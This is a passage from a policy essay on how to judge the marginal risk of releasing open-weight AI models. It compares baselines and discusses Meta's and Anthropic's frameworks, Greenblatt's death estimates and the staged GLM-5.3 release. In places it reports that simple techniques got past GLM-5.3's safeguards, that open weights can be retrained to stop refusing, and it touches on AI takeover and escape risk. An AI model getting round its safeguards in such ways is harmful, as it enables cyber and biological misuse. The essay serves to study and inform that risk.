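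An uplift test and the 2025 test can give opposite results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the best existing open model and a 15% chance with a new one. The uplift test would show an increase of ten percentage points, far above any sensible margin. Read literally, the 2025 test would still clear the new model, because it is not strictly necessary for an attack that could already succeed without it. Meta might have answered that a scenario includes its likelihood or cost, so that a cheaper or more reliable attack counts as a new scenario. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applied the test.

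Testing whether a model is necessary for an attack also gives the wrong result when several developers release similar models. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, neither model is necessary, since the attacker could use the other. Both pass the test, even though the attack would be impossible if neither company released its model. Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable, because otherwise none of them would be.

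In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute to" its main standard instead. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, so it no longer has to be indispensable. In the example above, a rise from 5% to 15% could well meet this standard. The two-company problem also becomes less severe, because a model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attacker could have used another one.

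Meta still uses the old phrase in its critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. The definition still calls such a model "an essential controlling factor", but it is looser than before because it leaves out the sentence saying the scenario would not occur without this particular model. A model also reaches the threshold if its continued development contributes substantially to such a scenario.

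Meta made the main threshold easier to reach but the consequences milder. The instruction for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to deploying it with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower in 2026. For an open release, Meta says it will consider adversaries who change the model's behaviour through further training, so safeguards that work only on the original version should not be enough.

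Meta's framework does not settle on one baseline. It is limited to "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve using existing tools without general-purpose AI, and this is close to a fixed baseline. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, a baseline that moves as new models are released. A new model could therefore contribute to an outcome that Meta counts as net new, yet show hardly any uplift in a trial because the control group already had a good model. Meta would then have to judge whether the contribution was substantial, and two reviewers following the framework faithfully could disagree.

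### Matching a safe system and matching a dangerous one

Comparing new systems with existing ones is an established practice in other industries. In European transport, the GAMAB rule (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

Unlike the moving baseline, the railway rule compares a new system with one that people ride every day and whose level of safety regulators have already accepted. A new line that is just as safe keeps its passengers at a level of risk that somebody has examined and found tolerable. As the technology improves, the next system has to meet a higher standard.

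A dangerous open model offers no such assurance. It may be available only because its developer was careless, tested it badly, or didn't think the risk was its concern. A second developer that shows its own model is no worse has not shown that this level of danger is tolerable, and nobody may have assessed that for the first model either. When the most capable open model is also the most dangerous, each release that goes beyond it lowers the standard for the next. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

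Biosecurity offers a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen brings a new risk. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, so here too somebody has decided that the existing work is acceptable. In most cases, no authority has made that decision about the models that developers of open models compare their own with.

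Supporters of the moving baseline can accept all of this. They can think the existing model is dangerous and still argue that withholding another one would not make it any safer. That is a claim about what a single developer can prevent, and it may well be true. GAMAB supports a different claim, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer that has shown its release adds almost nothing to the danger has a good answer to the charge of having made things worse, but it has not shown that its model is safe enough to use. A regulator who discovered that existing trains were killing their passengers would take them out of service, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Withholding a similar model can therefore make little difference, even when the existing danger is serious.

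## The case for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk

Even if each developer is right that withholding its own model would make little difference, the danger may still grow with every release. A moving baseline hides that growth, because last year's increase becomes part of this year's baseline. Critics propose that reviewers either compare each model with a baseline fixed at a past date or judge the total risk against a set limit.

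A fixed baseline with a set acceptance margin amounts to a limit on total risk, while a moving baseline limits only the increase from each release. In the earlier invented example, an attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time with ordinary resources and 5.0% of the time with the best existing open model. If the baseline is fixed at 2.0% and the margin is 1 percentage point, a release passes only if the attacker's chance of success afterwards is 3.0% or less.

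A direct limit on total risk needs more evidence than a fixed baseline. Testers can apply a fixed baseline by comparing people who have the new model with people who have older tools. To apply a direct limit, they also have to estimate how many attackers there are and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Michael Chen and Jide Alaga's 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrasts a fixed, pre-AI baseline with a post-AI one that includes the "most risk-enabling models already available". These need not be the most capable models. For example, a model that is best at mathematics but weak in biology would not set the baseline for biological misuse.

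Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline applied. Meta's phrase "net new," for example, can imply different baselines. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum took it to mean outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. That baseline moves as new tools are released, whereas Meta's 2026 text comes close to a fixed one. Someone who read only that a model enabled nothing "net new" could not tell how much danger Meta had subtracted as part of the baseline.

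Chen and Alaga worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They still accept either baseline, but they want developers to say which one they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The last recommendation is harder to follow for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Preparing would require either better defences outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or an agreement to stop releasing weights before total risk gets too high.

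### Ten small steps

Suppose that developers release ten open models one after another, and that each raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.5 points over the best model before it. The acceptance margin is 1 point, so every release passes easily under a moving baseline. After *n* releases, the chance of success is

5.0 + 0.5*n* percent,

or 10.0% after the tenth. That is double the chance before the first of the ten, and 8 points above the fixed baseline of 2.0%. With 40 attempts, the expected number of successes rises from 2.0 to 4.0, although no reviewer ever saw an increase of more than 0.2.

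The table compares three rules for the same ten models, assuming that developers withhold any model that fails. All the numbers, including the 7.0% limit, are fictional.

| Rule | Models that pass | Chance of success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, margin of 1 point | All ten | 10.0% |
| Limit of 7.0% on the total | The first four | 7.0% |
| Fixed baseline of 2.0%, margin of 1 point | None | 5.0% |

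A smaller margin under the moving baseline would not necessarily help. With a margin of 0.5 points, all ten models would still pass, and with a margin of 0.4, developers could reach 10.0% in thirteen smaller steps. A model that raised the chance from 5.0% to 10.0% at once would fail, but a single determined developer could reach the same level by publishing a series of intermediate versions that each passed.

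Reviewers could limit the increase in risk per year instead of per release. They would need one allowance for the whole industry, because ten companies that each added a point a year would together add ten points. Somebody would have to divide up the allowance, and a single company cannot do that for its competitors.

The arithmetic depends on each model being more useful to an attacker than the last. If all ten models gave the attacker a 5.5% chance and worked no better in combination, the chance would stay at 5.5% after the tenth. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of accumulated risk. Reviewers have to either keep earlier test results and add up the increases, or periodically compare the newest model with the original baseline.

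### A gradual rise and a race

Every developer in this example tests its model honestly, applies the margin it announced and keeps its safeguards in place. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone else.

One careless release can start a race. Suppose a developer skips its review and publishes a model that gives the attacker a 9.0% chance of success. Competitors previously limited to 6.0% (the old 5.0% plus the margin) can now release models at up to 10.0% and still pass. They may add only one more percentage point to the total, so the careless developer is responsible for most of the increase. But competitors now have little reason to keep safeguards that their customers dislike, and the next careless release would add to a higher level of risk.

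The race can even start before anyone has released a model. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a company should count the models it expects from competitors. If every company does, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Forecasts of releases could then help cause them. Reviewers could avoid this by limiting the reference set to models that people can already download, though this rule would frustrate a company that expects a rival's model next week.

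The two problems call for different remedies. A running total of risk would reveal a gradual rise even if every developer were careful. To stop a race, reviewers could refuse to let a model that had never passed a proper review loosen the standard for others. This would make the baseline less accurate, because an attacker can use a carelessly released model as easily as any other. The baseline would describe what attackers would have had if every developer had behaved responsibly, rather than what they actually have.

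Williams and colleagues also expect that a sudden collapse of standards would probably attract public attention, whereas people might not notice a slow rise in risk until an incident made it visible. With open weights, however, a sudden collapse would be no easier to reverse than a slow rise.

### When no one contributor makes the difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" takes its title from an old excuse. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because the project will go ahead anyway. Supporters of the moving baseline similarly argue that releasing a model makes little difference if similar models will be available anyway, and both claims may be true.

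Glover also describes a hundred armed bandits who steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later develop scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. An acceptance margin can hide such fractions. If reviewers treat every increase below 1 point as zero, they count ten increases of 0.5 points as a total of zero, although the attacker's chance has doubled.

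In other cases, each contribution is enough to cause all the harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two developers about to release equally dangerous models are in much the same position.

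How much risk counterfactual assessments miss depends on how likely the other releases are. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of releasing a model that makes a certain attack possible, and one release is enough. The chance of at least one release is 87.5%. Without one of the developers, it falls to 75%, so each developer adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk from the other two. The three contributions add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the total risk.

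If each developer's chance were only 1%, the total would be 2.97%, and the three contributions would account for nearly all of it, at 2.94 points. If all three were certain to release, each would contribute zero to a danger of 100%. Comparing each developer with the others therefore works well when danger is unlikely and worst when it is nearly certain. The shortfall grows if the developers' risks are correlated, since developers who use similar methods may all overlook the same flaw. But an extra developer can also intensify competition and push the others to take more risk, which would make its real contribution larger than these figures suggest.

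Some courts have refused to let several wrongdoers escape liability in this way. Williams and colleagues made the point with their five asbestos mines. English law reached a related result in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos dust and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Medical evidence could not establish which employer's dust was to blame. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages because each employer had materially increased the risk. The difficulty in *Fairchild* was a lack of proof, whereas the mines example had too many sufficient causes, but in both cases the ordinary but-for test would have denied a wronged worker compensation.

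Williams and colleagues think that an AI company might face liability on similar grounds, especially if several models helped harm one person, as they might with fake intimate images. A company that recognised a risk, added safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They leave a full legal analysis to others. Courts might well treat a developer differently from a mine owner, because a criminal's decision to misuse a model comes between the release and the harm.

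These arguments are most convincing when developers have not yet decided whether to release their models. Parfit's two killers could both have chosen not to shoot. But a developer that finds a dangerous model already online cannot join its publisher in abstaining, and withholding a copy does not help the victims of the original. Anyone who thinks the developer should still withhold the copy needs a further reason, such as the example that withholding sets or its effect on what other developers do next.

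Even under a straightforward moving baseline, another developer's carelessness does not excuse every kind of harm. Williams and colleagues observe that if two models each carry a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both could double the probability. The harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people who receive it. In these cases the other developer's release does not reduce the new model's contribution to the harm.

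Some developers argue instead that their presence in the industry does enough good to outweigh the harm. A company might say that it does valuable safety research or would handle a powerful model more responsibly than its rivals. That may be true, but it is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence, beyond a finding that the marginal risk is small.

### Problems with a fixed baseline

A strong objection to a fixed baseline is that it holds developers responsible for harm they cannot prevent. In the invented example, a new model that matched the existing open one would fail the 3.0% limit, and people would lose its other benefits without being any safer.

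How much they lose depends on whether the developer can remove the dangerous ability. Suppose it can produce a version that is good at Swahili and medical notes but gives the attacker only a 2.5% chance. That version would pass if reviewers judged it by itself, even though attackers could still get a 5.0% chance elsewhere. The fixed baseline would then give the developer a reason to make its model safer, whereas the original version would pass under a moving baseline. The objection is strongest when the useful and dangerous abilities are too closely connected to separate, as they may be in a model for biological research.

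The technology of a past year also becomes harder to reproduce over time. A control group with "2023 technology" should search the web as it was in 2023, but today's web contains years of later material, and many search engines offer answers written by AI. Volunteers may have learned from AI models before the study. Open models from 2023 are easier to recover, since anyone who kept the weights can still run them, but developers may have shut down the hosted models from that year.

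Testers could instead reuse the results of a control group from 2023, but the comparison would then mix the effect of the new model with differences in the volunteers, the task and the scoring. They could also give a present-day control group everything except recent AI. This is easier to arrange, but it measures something slightly different, because the group would also benefit from improvements in laboratory equipment and published biology since 2023. A reviewer should include those improvements in the baseline to isolate the effect of AI, but exclude them to measure how much more dangerous the world has become.

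There is no obvious date for a fixed baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves out models that Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes, and a company could pick a later year to make its new model look better. Other parts of the test can also change while the date stays fixed. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the new threshold narrower because it covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. That may be the right threat to focus on, but anyone comparing results over time has to check that neither the threshold nor the date has changed.

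### Limits on total risk

A limit on total risk avoids the need to reconstruct past risk levels. It is also the natural choice for a danger that AI creates. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on marginal risk where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, and contrast such problems with new risks, such as an AI system going rogue. Without AI, the risk from rogue AI is zero, so subtracting a pre-AI baseline changes nothing. Biological weapons existed long before AI, but an attack that only a new model made possible would be closer to a new risk.

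To set such a limit, a regulator must decide what counts as a catastrophe and how high a chance of one is acceptable. Britain's National Risk Register, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, defines an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few people would accept that risk merely because each developer had added a small part of it.

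Estimating total risk is the hard part. Engineers can base estimates for nuclear power on how often components have failed, but the Forum says that estimates for frontier AI rely more on expert opinion. Developers of ordinary AI systems face the same difficulty. They often cannot find out how a new system, or the process it will replace, performs against the truth, so *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the two. Open models do not replace earlier ones, however, so a good result in such a comparison is weaker evidence about the risk that remains.

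Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons shows how wide the uncertainty can be. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

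The high estimate is 400 times the low one. If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade, the low estimate would be well under the limit and the high one would be 20 times over it. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure may be too low, partly because the historical record suggests states are more likely to make the attempt, and partly because of accidents. A limit on total risk could therefore produce the same kind of dispute as the choice of baseline, with the two sides arguing over probabilities instead.

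Marginal risk looks easier to measure than total risk partly because uplift trials leave out the number of attackers. But a half-percentage-point increase in the success rate means 0.2 more successes if there are 40 attempts and 2 more if there are 400. A reviewer who accepts that increase without knowing which number of attempts is more realistic has made the difficult estimate implicitly. Comparison is still very useful for ranking models, since the number of attackers matters less when the same people would use any of them.

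One way to act on poor estimates is to use the top of the range and require the developer to show that even this level of risk is tolerable. If the range is wide, this can block a safe release, though that is easier to justify when nobody could reverse the release.

### Total risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2026 policy is meant to account for total risk without committing the company to limit it alone. The policy separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations to the industry, partly because no company can provide some safeguards by itself (Anthropic, 2026). The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

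The company had also found its own thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

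Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. "Absolute" risk here means the risk from Anthropic's own models, not total risk in the world. The company must make extra disclosures about competitors only if it relies on a marginal risk argument, which its policy defines as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", since governments might be able to prevent some risks that a single company cannot.

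Anthropic's August 2026 report covered both absolute and marginal risk. Mowshowitz says it rated the biological risk as low but not negligible, which he finds reasonable for now. The company also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Comparing Anthropic's models only with competitors' models might not have revealed this increase, because those models could have become more dangerous at the same time.

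The headline of that article refers to Anthropic's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic published its February Risk Report during this period, which shows how an estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards can be wrong if some of the safeguards aren't running. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the same report's argument that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

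Anthropic does not have to stop when the reported total risk is high, though it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to GovAI, the earlier policy started from demanding safeguards that Anthropic could relax because of competitors, while the new one starts from more modest safeguards that it may strengthen because of them.

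GovAI thinks the old policy had a serious flaw of its own. Reaching a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had reached one. Under the new policy, the company can report a high risk without having to stop work, which makes it easier to be candid. But GovAI doubts that reporting an unacceptable risk while continuing work would cause the same public reaction as a pause.

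Developers of open-weight models could publish similar reports, which would give readers an estimate of total risk that a comparison with existing models leaves out. But if a developer raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" six months after release, it could do little more than warn people and withhold its next model. A limit on total risk for open-weight models therefore has to apply before release and leave enough margin in case the estimate is too low.

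## The case for comparing open release with controlled access

A developer with a finished model can usually offer it through its own service, give it only to vetted users, or publish the weights later, so the alternative to open release is rarely deleting the model. Supporters of the controlled-access baseline think reviewers should compare open release with whichever option the developer would otherwise choose. Since the model is the same in both cases, the comparison isolates the effect of letting anyone copy the weights, alter them and run them unobserved.

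Controlled access is a suitable baseline only if the developer could and would offer it. A university group that cannot afford to run a service might otherwise publish nothing, so reviewers would learn little from comparing its release with a hypothetical service with safeguards. This baseline also shares a weakness with the moving baseline, because if the hosted version is itself dangerous, open release may add little risk and still leave the total too high.

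### Equal ability, unequal risk

Tse and colleagues recommend comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, and think an open model adds minimal risk if its abilities are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". A closed model's ability to explain a dangerous procedure is not accessible to most attackers if the model refuses to explain it and the developer bans people who keep asking. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anyone who counts those models as existing sources of such help has to consider how much of it gets past the safeguards.

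The invented example from earlier can show the size of the mistake. An attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time with ordinary resources and 5.5% with the new weights. Let *g* be the share of attackers who get the hosted model's full help despite its safeguards, and suppose the rest get none. With hosted access only, the average chance of success is 2.0 + 3.5*g* percent, so open release adds

3.5(1 − *g*) percentage points.

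The earlier figure of 2.5% for the hosted service corresponds to a *g* of about 14%, and open release then adds 3.0 points. But if a tester switches off the hosted model's safeguards and uses that version as the baseline, *g* becomes 100% and the increase falls to zero, because the tester has compared the model with itself. Testing an unguarded closed model is a good way to find out what it can do, but it doesn't measure what an attacker can get from the guarded one.

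The formula also shows what a defender of open release would need to prove. With an acceptance margin of 1 point, the release passes only if at least 71% of attackers could get past the hosted safeguards. (This leaves out other open models, which attackers might use instead.)

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the difference in biological weapons risk between open and guarded models. He considered models capable of significantly helping amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. He estimated that releasing such models with open weights would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Deaths would probably be far lower in most years, but could be in the millions in a rare year.

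His counterfactual is a world in which nobody releases open models this capable and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. His estimate of 100,000 deaths a year therefore covers all such open models together. It does not apply to the next release alone if similar models are already online or if closed models are badly guarded.

Greenblatt says COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and guesses that these open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a point, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. He does stress that rare, enormous events account for much of the risk.

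Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One critic pointed out that terrorists could already do a great deal of damage cheaply without biological weapons, and mostly don't. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be attackers reduces the risk substantially, but he could not confidently rule out a handful of attempts. He also worried that a widely reported early attack could inspire imitators, as has happened with mass shootings.

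At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt thinks that to make up for this, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with a world where people can use the same models through closed services. He doubts they would.

Yet he concludes that the releases would probably do more good than harm, because he is much more worried about AI systems taking over from humans. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes related to AI. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model however they like and study its internals. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could help prevent both AI takeover and people using AI to seize power.

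The larger risk dominates because its expected death toll is so high. If 20% of about 8 billion people are expected to die, that is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release would then save more lives than it took if it reduced that number by more than 100,000, or one part in 16,000. For someone who expected only one person in a thousand to die, the reduction would have to exceed one part in 80, which is much harder to believe.

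But open weights could also make the larger risk worse. Greenblatt acknowledges that they may help outsiders advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad. On his figures, a net increase of one part in 16,000 would double the expected death toll from open release. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights raise or lower the larger risk.

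Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, given their certain harms and uncertain benefits, and he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He expects his view to change for more capable models, such as those that could speed up AI research by 50% or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also wants developers of open models to keep virology out of the training data and support better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

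### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.AI offered a model through controlled access and published its weights two weeks later. The company was worried about cyberattacks rather than biology, but the case shows what can change on the day the weights come out.

Z.AI released the previous model, GLM-5.2, with open weights in June. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and all its gains come from further training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cybersecurity ability "developed faster than we expected".

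| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| Exploitation tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

When Z.AI announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, write that vetted security partners tested the model before wider access began. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.AI's launch material as offering access "initially" through its programming interface, its coding subscription and its ZCode tool. It is unclear from these two accounts how long the partners had exclusive access.

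Z.AI said it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights appeared on the hosting platform Hugging Face on 28 August. Anyone could then run their own copy without the screening and monitoring, and could train it to stop refusing. Releasing the weights did not change the model's capabilities, so a comparison with a controlled-access baseline would measure the effect of losing these protections.

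The model card gives no results from the safety evaluations, so readers cannot tell what the partners found or what Z.AI changed in response. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and three that people had trained further.

The delay also gave defenders a little time. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Around the time of the launch, news.baeke.info (2026) counted 53 of these as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. Owners may have fixed some of the embargoed flaws before 28 August, but two weeks is very little time to fix more than two thousand. After that date, an attacker could use the same model to look for the flaws that remained.

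In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with abilities similar to GLM-5.3's, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe this as a head start that ended when models like GLM-5.3 arrived. They found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison needs some caution because they work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models. If they are right about GLM-5.3, its training also gave the hosted version little protection, so publishing the weights added less risk than it would have for a well-guarded model.

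Their analysis came a month after Z.AI released the weights. Most other outside evidence also came after the release, including a CAISI assessment in September and a test by the security firm Irregular in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. If Z.AI had still been offering GLM-5.3 only as a service, it could have tightened access in response to these findings.

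Even so, the delay was unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Three months later, Concordia AI and Z.AI published their joint framework, in which Tse and colleagues argue that reviewers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of an open model can't control who uses it, where they run it or how they modify it. The threshold also depends on society's defences. A model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once more companies check orders for synthetic DNA.

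The thresholds help determine whether a model falls in the green, yellow or red zone. In the yellow zone, access should be staged or vetted because customer checks and answer filters, which can make a closed model acceptable, stop working once the weights are public. A model qualifies for full release in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. If reviewers move a model to the red zone after its release, only society's wider defences can reduce the harm.

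This standard is demanding, and Z.AI has not shown publicly that GLM-5.3 met it. The framework came out after the release, but it presents GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing between release channels. Staging the release was a good precaution, but full release needed evidence about modified versions, which the model card does not contain.

Tse and colleagues also base a developer's duties on how its open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model "well below the frontier" needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

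This last rule can conflict with the lower thresholds. Suppose that, on an invented scale of dangerous ability, the threshold is 60 for closed models and 50 for open ones. An open model scores 55, so its developer should restrict it. If the best closed model scores 58, the open model is close to the frontier and gets a thorough evaluation. A year later, the best closed model scores 90. Another open model that scores 55 is well below the frontier and gets a simplified evaluation, although it would help an attacker as much as the first one. The better closed model makes the open one less dangerous only if attackers can use the closed model, which its safeguards are meant to prevent.

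The rule has two possible justifications. The framework covers only models that approach or match the frontier in risky areas, so the lighter measures may be meant mainly to spare small, harmless models paperwork. People defending against misuse may also have better closed models by then and be able to cope with a 55. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find and repair the flaws that a weaker one would exploit. It is less convincing in biology, because better AI does not by itself produce vaccines or get DNA orders checked.

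The developers would also have to agree on what "well below" means, because the framework gives no figure. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the closed models at finding flaws but completed fewer than half as many exploitation tasks as the best of them. GLM-5.2 was further behind, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put its lag at four to seven months. Yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and the model's lag did not make that help harmless.

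The rules would be consistent if reviewers applied them in order. They would first establish that a model, including modified versions of it, falls below the lower threshold for open release. The model's lag behind the best closed models would justify lighter duties only after that. The first step requires a thorough test of what the model can do after modification, so a simplified evaluation would not be enough.

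### What controlled access leaks and what it costs

Defenders of open weights can object that this comparison makes controlled access look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service, and that people have misused closed models through their ordinary user interfaces. The lapse in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons is another example. A reviewer therefore has to judge safeguards by how they work in practice. In the formula above, weaker safeguards on the hosted model mean a higher *g* and a smaller increase from opening the weights. But a developer can fix a hosted model's safeguards later, so a high *g* on the day of release is only weak evidence that opening the weights adds little risk.

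Controlled access also shuts out people with good reasons to use a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. This could exclude someone who maintains widely used free software alone in their spare time. That person might benefit more from such a model than a bank with its own security department. Hosted models are also of little use in places without a reliable internet connection.

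Open weights also let scientists do more thorough research, including outside checks on a developer's claims. People disagree about how much safety research depends on the largest open models. One response to Greenblatt's argument was that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could delay releasing their most capable weights with little harm to this research. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

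Defenders of computer systems also gain from openness. They can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines without waiting for a supplier's permission, and even Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Tse and colleagues think openness reduces overall risk only if these defensive uses spread faster than attackers gain access to more capable models.

All these benefits belong in the comparison, but with the same baseline as the risks. Writing B for benefit and R for risk, in whatever common unit a reviewer can defend, the case for open release depends on whether

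B(open) − B(controlled) > R(open) − R(controlled).

The left-hand side counts only what people could not do equally well through the hosted service. A programmer who would happily use either version adds nothing, while a clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company adds the full value of its use. Supporters of openness who credit the release with all the model's benefits make the same error as critics who blame it for all the model's dangers.

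The comparison also changes if the alternative to open release is a delay. If the weights are held back for two weeks, the clinic loses two weeks of use, which is a small loss if defenders repair serious flaws in the meantime. The delay might need to be far longer for a model that could help with biological weapons, because laboratories take months or years to develop vaccines and governments are slow to require checks on DNA orders. If nobody uses the time to improve defences, the delay only postpones the risk.

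## Whether attackers would use another model instead

The moving baseline depends on the assumption that an attacker who cannot get the new model will use the existing one and do about as well with it. Equal test scores for the two models do not establish this, because the attacker also has to find the existing model and get it running.

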